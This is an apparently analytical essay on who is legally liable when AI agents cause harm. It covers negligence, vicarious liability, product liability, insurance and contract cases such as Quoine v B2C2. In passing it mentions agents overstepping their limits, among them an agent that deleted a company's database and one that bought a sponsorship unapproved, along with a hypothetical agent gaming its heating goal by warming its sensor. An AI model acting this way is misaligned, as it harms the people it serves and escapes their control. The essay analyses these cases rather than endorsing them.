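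The result would also depend on who sued. If PocketOS sued the other companies, its own carelessness would count against it, and its contracts might limit what it could recover. If a car rental business sued over lost bookings, PocketOS would be a defendant. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that contracts between businesses and their suppliers don't bind consumers or regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Courts may also be sceptical of a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent.

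If California law applied, AB 316 would prevent PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic from arguing that the agent autonomously caused the loss. The cloud provider might fall outside the statute, because it received the agent's command but did not develop, modify or use the agent. This would help the provider little, because it would still have to explain why one command could delete everything.

### Is an AI agent like an employee?

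Under vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for inaccuracies in them. If it weren't liable when AI wrote the summaries, it would have a reason to replace those workers with AI. This argument about incentives is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on AI being much like a person.

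The comparison is harder to apply in detail. Vicarious liability passes an employee's wrong on to the employer. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist, the court first asks whether the driver was careless. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so it has committed no wrong to pass on. A court could ask instead whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. That test works for an error like leaving a stove on, but some machine errors, such as mistaking snow for a wolf, have no obvious human equivalent.

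Yao would adapt the rule that excuses employers when an employee departs from the job for personal reasons. The rule suits AI agents poorly because they don't normally have personal reasons, and Anthropic found none in its four incidents. If courts treated every unwanted act as a departure from the job, they would bring back the defence that AB 316 bars. It would be better for courts to treat anything an agent does in pursuit of its task as part of the job, even when the agent does it badly.

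It may also be unclear who the employer is. Schneier's approach points to the deployer, but a landlord can't retrain an agent as an employer can retrain staff, and only the developer may be able to. A US court allowed discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. PYMNTS explains that this meant Workday could be directly liable as well as the employers.

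AI systems also differ from human employees in the scale of their errors. Schneier cites tests in which Google's AI Overviews were wrong about 10% of the time and estimates that, at more than 5 trillion searches a year, they produce 16,000 false summaries every second. The figure is too high if some searches don't produce a summary, but no human writer could make even a small fraction of that number of mistakes. An employer can often deal with a careless employee by dismissing them, but a fault in a widely used model affects everyone who relies on it until the developer fixes it.

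### Should the AI itself be liable?

Some people would go further and make the AI a legal person that can own property and be sued. The AI wouldn't have to be conscious, since companies are legal persons too. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause.

The case for this is strongest when no human was careless, or when so many people contributed to an accident that the victim can't work out whom to sue. If the AI had its own insurance or funds, the victim could claim against it directly. In a case like PocketOS's, the companies could then argue among themselves about who should pay.

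The main objection is that personhood could protect the people who profit from AI. The Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316 quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against ideas that would let those who "profited from the development of AIs ultimately avoid liability". Suppose the stove agent were a legal person with a fund of $100,000, and the fire caused $2 million of harm. If only the agent were liable, $1.9 million of that harm would go uncompensated, and the developer would have much less reason to fit the $20 cut-off switch.

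Legislators could require a $2 million fund, but the developer or landlord would have to provide the money. Compulsory insurance would achieve the same thing without creating a new legal person. They could also make the AI liable alongside the companies. This would avoid shielding the companies, but it would help victims only if somebody had given the AI enough money to pay. Personhood would be more useful if an AI system earned and held its own money and no person or company controlled it, because suing the system might then be the only way to reach that money.

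## Does strict or product liability remove the need to foresee the harm?

Suppose the developer of the stove agent took reasonable care and the fire happened anyway. The tenant would lose a negligence claim, but under strict liability the developer could still have to pay. Strict liability seems to remove the need to argue about what a reasonable engineer could have foreseen.

Strict or product liability only partly removes the need to foresee the harm. Product liability covers only defective products, and American courts often decide whether a product was defective by asking which risks were foreseeable. The European Union's new rules rely on foreseeability much less, although a maker can still escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect.

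### Who pays for a wrong estimate?

Imagine a developer deciding whether to spend $2 million on a precaution that would prevent a $500 million accident. It believes the chance of the accident is 0.1%, but the true chance is 1%.

| Chance of the accident | Expected loss | Is the $2 million precaution worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (believed) | $0.5 million | No |
| 1% (true) | $5 million | Yes |

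If 0.1% was a reasonable estimate, the developer was not careless to leave out the precaution, and the victims bear the whole $500 million loss. Under strict liability, the developer pays for that loss even if its mistaken estimate was reasonable.

Strict liability doesn't correct the estimate by itself. A developer that still believes the 0.1% figure will skip the precaution under either rule. But strict liability gives it a reason to find the true figure. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a flaw that creates a 1% risk of the accident, and a 90% chance that there is no flaw and no risk. That averages out at 0.1%. If it does nothing, its expected loss is $500,000. If it runs a test that reliably detects the flaw, it will need the precaution only one time in ten, at an expected cost of

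10% × $2 million = $200,000

So the developer should be willing to pay up to $300,000 for the test.

Under negligence, the same test could be a bad investment. A developer that finds the flaw has to spend $2 million or be careless, while one that never looks may owe nothing. A court could decide that failing to test was itself careless, which would restore some of the incentive to test. But the claimant would have to show that a reasonable developer would have run a test that revealed the flaw, and outsiders rarely know enough about a model to do so.

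Strict liability can also affect whether a company releases a product. Suppose a product earns $2 million a year but, even with every reasonable precaution, causes an average of $3 million a year in harm to other people. A careful company could sell it profitably under negligence, but not under strict liability. Erdélyi and Erdélyi accept this economic argument, although they oppose strict liability for AI in general.

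### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Some strict liability applies to activities rather than products. In the United States, the usual example is blasting with explosives. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits this liability to activities that create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

English law has a similar limit. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent on its floor for years. The solvent seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords rejected the water company's strict liability claim because nobody at the tannery could reasonably have foreseen damage of that kind when the spills happened.

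Erdélyi and Erdélyi think strict liability still requires foreseeability because of its purpose. The law imposes it on people who create a source of danger they can control, and nobody can control a danger they can't recognise. This explains why the danger must be foreseeable, but not why the particular accident must be. A company that uses explosives is liable even if the blast sends a rock in a direction no engineer would have predicted.

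### Defective products in American law

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and its maker is liable however careful it was. For example, one bottle in a batch might explode because its glass is too thin. The developer intended the stove agent to warm the room, so if it had learned to warm the sensor instead, the tenant might try to use this rule. The developer would answer that every copy of the agent has the same parameters and works the same way. Courts usually treat a flaw shared by every unit as a design flaw, so the developer would probably win. If they didn't, any gap between a learned goal and an intended one might count as a manufacturing defect.

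Foreseeability matters more in design claims. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm" and leaving it out made the product unsafe. The test for inadequate warnings is similar. In the stove case, the $20 cut-off switch is an obvious alternative, but the tenant and the developer would again argue about how broadly to describe the risk.

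Abungu says that foreseeability doesn't play the same structural role in these claims as in negligence. This is correct, because a judge doesn't normally need to decide first whether the developer owed a duty. But in states that follow this Restatement, foreseeability still helps determine whether the product was defective.

Courts have sometimes tried to remove the need for foreseeability. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that asbestos companies could be liable for not warning of a danger even if it was unknowable when they sold their products. Critics objected that nobody can warn of an unknown danger, and two years later the court limited the ruling to the circumstances of that case.

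Another approach is to judge a product by whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The tenant would have a strong case under this test, since few people expect a heating program to light a stove while they are asleep. The developer's ability to predict the harm matters much less, although the product's use must still have been intended or reasonably foreseeable. Florida's Supreme Court preferred this approach in 2015, and two of the most important recent cases about AI and automated driving arose under Florida law.

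### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that strict product liability did not apply because the chatbot was software rather than a tangible good.

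In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument and let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia could therefore complain, for example, that the app did not check users' ages, even though the alleged harm came through conversation. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the decision as extending reasoning that courts had already applied to social media platforms.

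The distinction between design and expression would be easy to apply in the stove case, because lighting a burner doesn't express ideas. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The claimant would have to identify a faulty feature, such as the lack of a check on answers about drug doses, and not just object to the words.

*Garcia* is also only a preliminary ruling. Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

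### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers the car but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car drove through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed McGee, who had also been pressing the accelerator. The claimants argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that its warnings were inadequate. Federal accident investigators had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable roads.

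In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

Foreseeability mattered even though the claims were for strict liability. The case against Tesla depended on the idea that a company should expect some drivers to look away and design its cars accordingly. Punitive damages also require serious misconduct, so what Tesla knew about the danger affected more than four-fifths of the money it was ordered to pay. But the surprising behaviour in this case came mainly from the driver, so the verdict is less helpful for judging cases where a machine does something nobody expected.

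A federal statute could make American law more uniform. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm caused by defective systems. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) sets out Directive 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985. The directive makes manufacturers liable without fault for death, personal injury and some other damage caused by defective products. Its definition of a product includes software, whether a customer installs it on a device or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product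 is liable for any resulting defect.

English law is narrower. Standalone software is unlikely to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, although a smart fridge may, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). A tenant in London could therefore have a product liability claim if the agent came built into the stove, but probably not if it was a separate app, even though the agent could be just as dangerous either way.

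Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, so foreseeability still matters. But they must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the directive, adds that a company that gives its product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for any harm that results.

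The recital addresses Scherer's paradox about designers who intend a machine to surprise people but don't intend the particular surprise. The developer can't escape liability by showing that the act was unexpected. But the recital doesn't make every harmful surprise a defect, so the tenant would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

The developer might also argue that the agent was safe when it was sold and became dangerous later. A manufacturer can normally use this defence, but not if the defect comes from software still within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which nearly every developer of a home agent keeps. If the agent learned to use the stove after it was sold, the developer would be as responsible as if it had sold the agent with that behaviour.

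Several companies can be liable for the same damage. If a defect in the underlying AI model made the agent defective, the model's supplier could be liable along with the agent's developer. A landlord who substantially modified the agent before putting it into a flat could count as a manufacturer too.

The victim can claim the full amount from any liable company, and a company's liability isn't reduced when someone else also contributed to the harm. If these rules had applied in *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed the victims all of their compensation instead of 33%, and could then have tried to recover some from McGee under national law. But European awards are usually much smaller than American ones, so the total would probably have been lower.

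### Proving a defect inside a neural network

The tenant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the tenant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It must also presume this if the tenant shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. Lighting a stove to heat a room might count as an obvious malfunction, although the developer could argue that the agent was carrying out its instructions.

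If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the fire, was likely. A recital gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. If the court presumes the defect or the link, the developer can try to disprove it. The lighter burden of proof should reduce a common problem in negligence cases, where a small claim needs an expensive expert.

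### Defects that science could not discover

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This brings back a kind of foreseeability, but a much stricter one, because the manufacturer is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible rather than what it or a typical competitor knew. The manufacturer also bears the burden of proof, whereas in negligence the claimant has to prove that the harm was foreseeable.

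The relevant date may also be later than the launch. A recital refers to knowledge throughout the period when the product was under the manufacturer's control. If researchers published the flaw a year after the agent's release, and the developer could still have updated the agent, the developer would struggle to argue that it isn't liable because nobody knew of the flaw at launch.

Whether the defence succeeds will depend largely on how a court describes the defect. If the court describes it as the lack of a cut-off switch, any engineer could have discovered it. The defence is more plausible if the court describes the defect as an obscure tendency to warm sensors that appeared only in unfamiliar homes. Judges will therefore have to decide how broadly to describe the defect, as they do with the harm when they assess foreseeability.

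Courts applying the 1985 directive have disagreed about whether the defence covers a known risk that no test can detect in a particular product. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but could not identify which bags. The High Court rejected the defence because the risk was known. An Amsterdam court had accepted the defence in 1999 in a similar case about HIV.

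The English approach would give AI developers little protection. They can't predict which task will go wrong, but they know that agents sometimes exploit flawed instructions or take unauthorised actions. If knowing about a kind of failure is enough to defeat the defence, developers could use it only for kinds that nobody had yet discovered. The Amsterdam approach would protect developers far more, since individual failures are often impossible to predict.

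Member states can also exclude the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. A person harmed by an undiscoverable flaw could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must write them into national law by the same date, but when Reed Smith reviewed their progress in the summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. If a state is late, claimants there will have difficulty relying on the new rules, because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law does. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but a substantial change, whether through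 an update or continuous learning, can make a product count as new.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Under the revised directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. It excludes purely financial loss and the destruction of data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted database, and Heyneman could not have claimed for the sponsorship his agent agreed to buy.

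A manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Companies that test unreleased models may be able to rely on this exemption, although "putting into service" can include a developer's own commercial use. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have claimed against OpenAI in any case.

These victims must rely on other law, which often requires them to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, but it would not have created strict liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

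The attacks by AI agents in 2026 revived the argument. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament that October. The socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook.

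Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI and doesn't compensate the people they harm. The revised product liability rules are a better reason for waiting, since nobody has yet seen how they work. But van Sparrentak is right that there is a gap, because those rules won't compensate companies, or people whose only loss is financial.

### Vladeck's common enterprise

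Even strict liability usually requires a victim to identify a defect and connect it to a company. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck considers accidents in which a driverless car clearly did something wrong but nobody can find out why. He would let courts infer liability from the accident itself. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe this as a court-run insurance system that has nothing to do with fault.

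Vladeck would also treat the companies that built the car as a common enterprise. American courts already use this idea in consumer protection cases to hold closely connected companies jointly liable. If a sensor company, a software company and a car maker all contributed to the car, the victim would not have to show which of them caused the crash. The companies could divide the cost among themselves, perhaps under contracts signed beforehand.

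Vladeck's rule would remove foreseeability more completely than product liability does, and it works best when a few companies jointly design a machine for a known purpose. It is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. The company that trained a model may never have heard of the landlord who installed an agent based on it, so calling them a common enterprise would stretch the idea a long way. The rule also needs a standard for deciding whether the machine behaved wrongly. A car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing plainly did, but a medical program that recommends a reasonable treatment may have done nothing wrong even if the patient dies.

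### Harm that a company could never pay for

Strict liability gives a company less incentive to be careful if it can't pay for the harm. In the example of the $500 million accident, suppose the developer has assets of only $50 million. Even if it knows that the true risk is 1%, it expects to lose only

1% × $50 million = $0.5 million

so it has no financial reason to spend $2 million on the precaution. The victims would also lose at least $450 million.

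Insolvency is a practical concern for AI companies. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and revenue problems. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share whatever is left with its other creditors.

Legislators could require developers to carry insurance. An insurer covering the full $500 million would charge at least $5 million for a 1% risk, and the developer could avoid most of that premium by buying the precaution. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and check that the precaution is in place. Britain already uses insurance this way for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim of an accident that the car caused while driving itself, and can then pursue the manufacturer.

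Clyde & Co warns that AI is harder to insure because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will seldom face more than 20. If all the customers use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average payout is $10 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second.

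Some risks are too large for any insurer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes using punitive damages for these in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $1 million. If the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident first, a court could add $990 million in punitive damages to the compensation for that accident. The expected cost to the company would be

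10% × $990 million = $99 million

which makes up the difference.

Most American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, or something close to it. Weil would drop that requirement because he wants the damages to make developers pay for the risk they created, rather than punish bad conduct. His proposal is one of the few that would make a company pay for a catastrophe before it happens, while the payment can still influence its decisions.

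But the court would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that hasn't happened, so somebody must still foresee the harm, even if only after the small accident. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the small accident did $1 million of harm, Weil's award would be 990 times that amount. Punitive damages would also come too late if the first accident were the catastrophe.

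### A compensation fund

Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a guarantee fund that would pay victims whom liability law can't help. Membership would be compulsory for AI companies, because otherwise the safest firms might stay out and leave the fund covering the riskiest ones. Companies would pay in advance, and riskier ones would pay more. Victims who accepted compensation would give up their right to sue.

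The fund would pay people quickly but be less good at preventing accidents. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that no-fault schemes can encourage carelessness, which is one reason they want contributions to reflect risk. But setting those contributions requires an accurate estimate of the risk. If the fund's managers, like the developer, mistakenly put the chance at 0.1%, they would charge about $500,000, and the developer would again have no reason to spend $2 million on the precaution. So a fund seems more useful as a supplement to strict liability than as a replacement for it. The revised EU directive allows member states to set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent or no one can be held liable, preferably without public money.

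### Would strict liability discourage innovation?

Erdélyi and Erdélyi fear that strict liability for all AI would "strangle" innovation. AI companies receive only part of the benefit of their inventions, they might argue, so making them pay for all the harm could stop useful products from reaching the market. Within negligence, they would change the Hand formula so that a developer is careless only if

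P × L > B + U

where U is the social usefulness of the technology.

This could excuse developers too easily. In the stove example, a $20 switch prevents an expected loss of $40. If a court set U at $30 because home agents are useful, the developer could leave out the switch, since $40 is less than $20 plus $30. But the switch would barely reduce the agent's usefulness. The court should count only the usefulness that the precaution would remove, which is already part of the burden B. If society wants to support a valuable technology, subsidising it is fairer than leaving the cost with the people it injures.

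In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) offers "a defense of doing less", arguing that laws written for particular technologies become outdated, discourage experiments and favour large companies, which can influence the rules and afford to comply with them. In Dickinson's view, general principles of tort and contract law have worked for earlier inventions and should work for AI. This argument is stronger against a special liability law for AI than against the revised EU directive, which extends an old general rule to all software.

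Strict liability can still be hard on small companies, since an established firm can survive a large claim that would ruin a new one. The directive helps a little by allowing a manufacturer to agree not to seek to recover compensation from a small company whose software it uses, though the victim can still claim from either company. Scherer's proposal goes further by reserving strict liability for systems that no agency has certified.

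Vladeck thinks a clear rule could help innovation, because companies could predict their costs and insure against them. This is plausible for driverless cars, since insurers have long experience of road accidents, but less so for a new general-purpose agent whose developer and insurer may not know whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%.

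## Whose knowledge and intention count when a machine acts?

Strict liability makes a company's state of mind largely irrelevant, but other parts of the law depend on what somebody knew or intended. A court may set a contract aside because one party knew the other had made a mistake, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind. When a machine makes the contract or carries out the act, the court must decide whose knowledge or intention counts.

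### Trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used its own software to trade there. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing offers, so the existing ones ran out. Six days later, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining prices that two customers could no longer repay the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

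B2C2's software normally based its prices on other traders' offers. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running if there were too few offers. That price now took effect, and the two programs made 13 trades at or just below 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although under its terms a completed order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

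Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a mistake by only one party to a contract. The law usually holds people to what they appear to have agreed, but Singapore recognises two exceptions for this kind of mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules that judges developed to prevent unfairness, a court can set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably.

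At common law, the mistake must concern the terms of the contract. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. If the contract said nothing about age, the trainer had to take them, even if the farmer had noticed the misunderstanding.

Nobody at either firm knew about the trades as they happened, so four of the five judges examined what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The software was deterministic, which means it always gave the same output for the same input, so they could trace its offers to his decisions. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also counted anything he or whoever ran the software learned before the trades took place. Otherwise a trader could discover a fault in the exchange and leave the program to profit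 from it.

For the majority, it was enough for Boonen to know of the type of mistake, without having predicted this particular one. "Programmers are not expected to be prophets", they wrote. This resembles the rule in negligence that a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm that occurred.

Quoine still lost. The majority held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in freak conditions. He did not know about the fault, and could have anticipated the trades only if he had foreseen "a perfect storm of events".

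Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which showed that it had seen at once that something was badly wrong. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen knew after the trades. They reasoned that both sides had chosen to trade without a final human check, and that a court should not add one.

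The majority's rule is more predictable, which matters in a market where people resell what they buy within seconds. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin elsewhere before Quoine reversed the trades. But the rule is very hard to satisfy, because a programmer can nearly always imagine some extraordinary event in which a sensible person might pay the price. Mance's approach seems fairer on these facts. He would have protected innocent third parties by refusing to undo a trade at their expense, and B2C2 would have lost little more than a windfall.

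### What if nobody chose the price?

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer with "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses that problem. When a firm contracts through a non-deterministic system with no human involved at the time, it is unclear whose state of mind a court should examine.

The majority could examine Boonen's state of mind because he had typed in the number 10 and could explain why. Determinism isn't quite the right dividing line, because a trained network can also be deterministic if engineers hold every condition constant.

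Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a network to make as much profit as possible in simulated markets, some of which contained faults. The network might learn to quote 250 times the usual price whenever other offers disappeared, because faulty programs sometimes paid it. Nobody at B2C2 would have chosen that price or known that the network would quote it. Under the majority's test, B2C2 would probably keep the money, even though its software would be much better at exploiting mistakes than Boonen's. B2C2 would also benefit under the test from not examining what the network had learned.

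A court could adapt the test by asking what the people who trained, tested and ran the network knew about its tendencies. The majority's willingness to consider later knowledge would help. If the network had made 20 earlier sales at more than 50 times the market price, and exchanges had reversed all of them because of faults, B2C2 would know what sort of buyer accepted such offers. But if the disputed sale were the first of its kind, nobody would have known. A reasonable firm might have found the tendency by testing, but in Singapore that would not be enough even in equity, which also requires unconscionable conduct. Mance's test avoids the difficulty because it doesn't depend on how anyone made the software.

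### The UNCITRAL rule on unexpected actions

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial laws that countries can choose to adopt, approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to perform it, unless the parties have agreed on another method. The person can't avoid attribution just because the outcome was unexpected.

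Article 8, which is optional, softens that rule. The other party may not rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the person to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it, and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

The article covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) explains that the drafters considered a separate rule on a user's state of mind. One suggestion was to infer that state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it. The drafters left this to judges because national laws differ so much.

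In *Quoine*, the unexpected action was buying ether at 250 times the market price. B2C2 could argue that anyone who lets a program buy at the best available price accepts the risk of a bad one. That is reasonable for a price 10% or even 50% too high, but hardly for this one. The trial judge accepted that one of the two customers had never contemplated such trades and said he could well understand why. The first condition therefore probably holds.

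The second depends on timing. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades happened, but by 6.15 the next morning the firm knew something had gone wrong. Article 8 doesn't specify whether knowledge gained after the trade counts. Even if such knowledge doesn't count, a court could ask what a reasonable person in B2C2's position would have known about a sale at that price, and the answer would probably favour Quoine's customers.

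| Test | Boonen's program | A trained program nobody had examined |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in *Quoine* | Trades stand | Trades probably stand |
| Lord Mance | Trades can be set aside | Trades can be set aside |
| Article 8 | B2C2 probably can't rely on the trades | B2C2 probably can't rely on the trades |

B2C2 could also argue that Article 8 does not apply, because it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible. B2C2 could still win if that clause counted as an agreement between the traders. Quoine had also posted a notice on its website saying that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not drawn enough attention to the notice to make it part of the contract. An exchange can avoid most of this litigation by including the right to cancel such trades in its main terms.

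Article 8 helps less when the other side has no reason to suspect a problem, as with the sponsorship that Heyneman's agent agreed to buy while he slept. A seller who receives an ordinary acceptance at an ordinary price can't be expected to know that the buyer will be horrified to learn of the purchase.

It is too early to say how widely countries will adopt the rule. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's older model law on electronic commerce, and a new Commonwealth text is meant to make UNCITRAL's later model laws easier to adopt. Businesses may adopt the rule by contract before countries enact it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved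 them as of May 2026.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention may let the people who use them escape liability. They would instead treat an AI program as an agent that creates risks on someone's behalf, and hold the people and companies behind it to objective standards, usually reasonable care. Where necessary, they would also have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In their view, using a machine instead of a person shouldn't lower anyone's duty of care.

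Defamation law shows what would change. In the United States, a senator who sues a newspaper over a false story must prove that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a language model invents a criminal record for the senator, it makes little sense to ask what the model knew. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the developer took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model, filtering its answers and fixing problems as they appeared. Someone who publishes the invented record would still face the ordinary rules, because people do have intentions. If that person designed the prompt to produce damaging claims whether or not they were true, the court should treat the published claim as a knowing or reckless falsehood.

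They would make a similar change in copyright, where a US court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Since a model can't infringe wilfully, they would look at whether its developer took reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as installing filters. A developer that did so could claim fair use without litigating each output.

They justify this by arguing that tests of actual knowledge or intention exist mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats had some awareness of how others would take his words. Without that requirement, people might censor themselves for fear of making an illegal threat by accident, a fear that a language model doesn't have.

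A developer that could be liable for every careless falsehood about a politician might make its model refuse to discuss politicians, and users would lose a way to learn about them. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't usually excuse a speaker because listeners want to hear the speech. That answers a claim for complete immunity, but it doesn't explain why a developer should have less protection than a newspaper.

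The main objection is to their premise. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point to experiments in which AI agents keep pursuing goals and develop their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. On this view, it matters whether a program deleted a rival's files through a random error or as a step in a plan, and a court applying a standard of reasonable care could overlook that difference.

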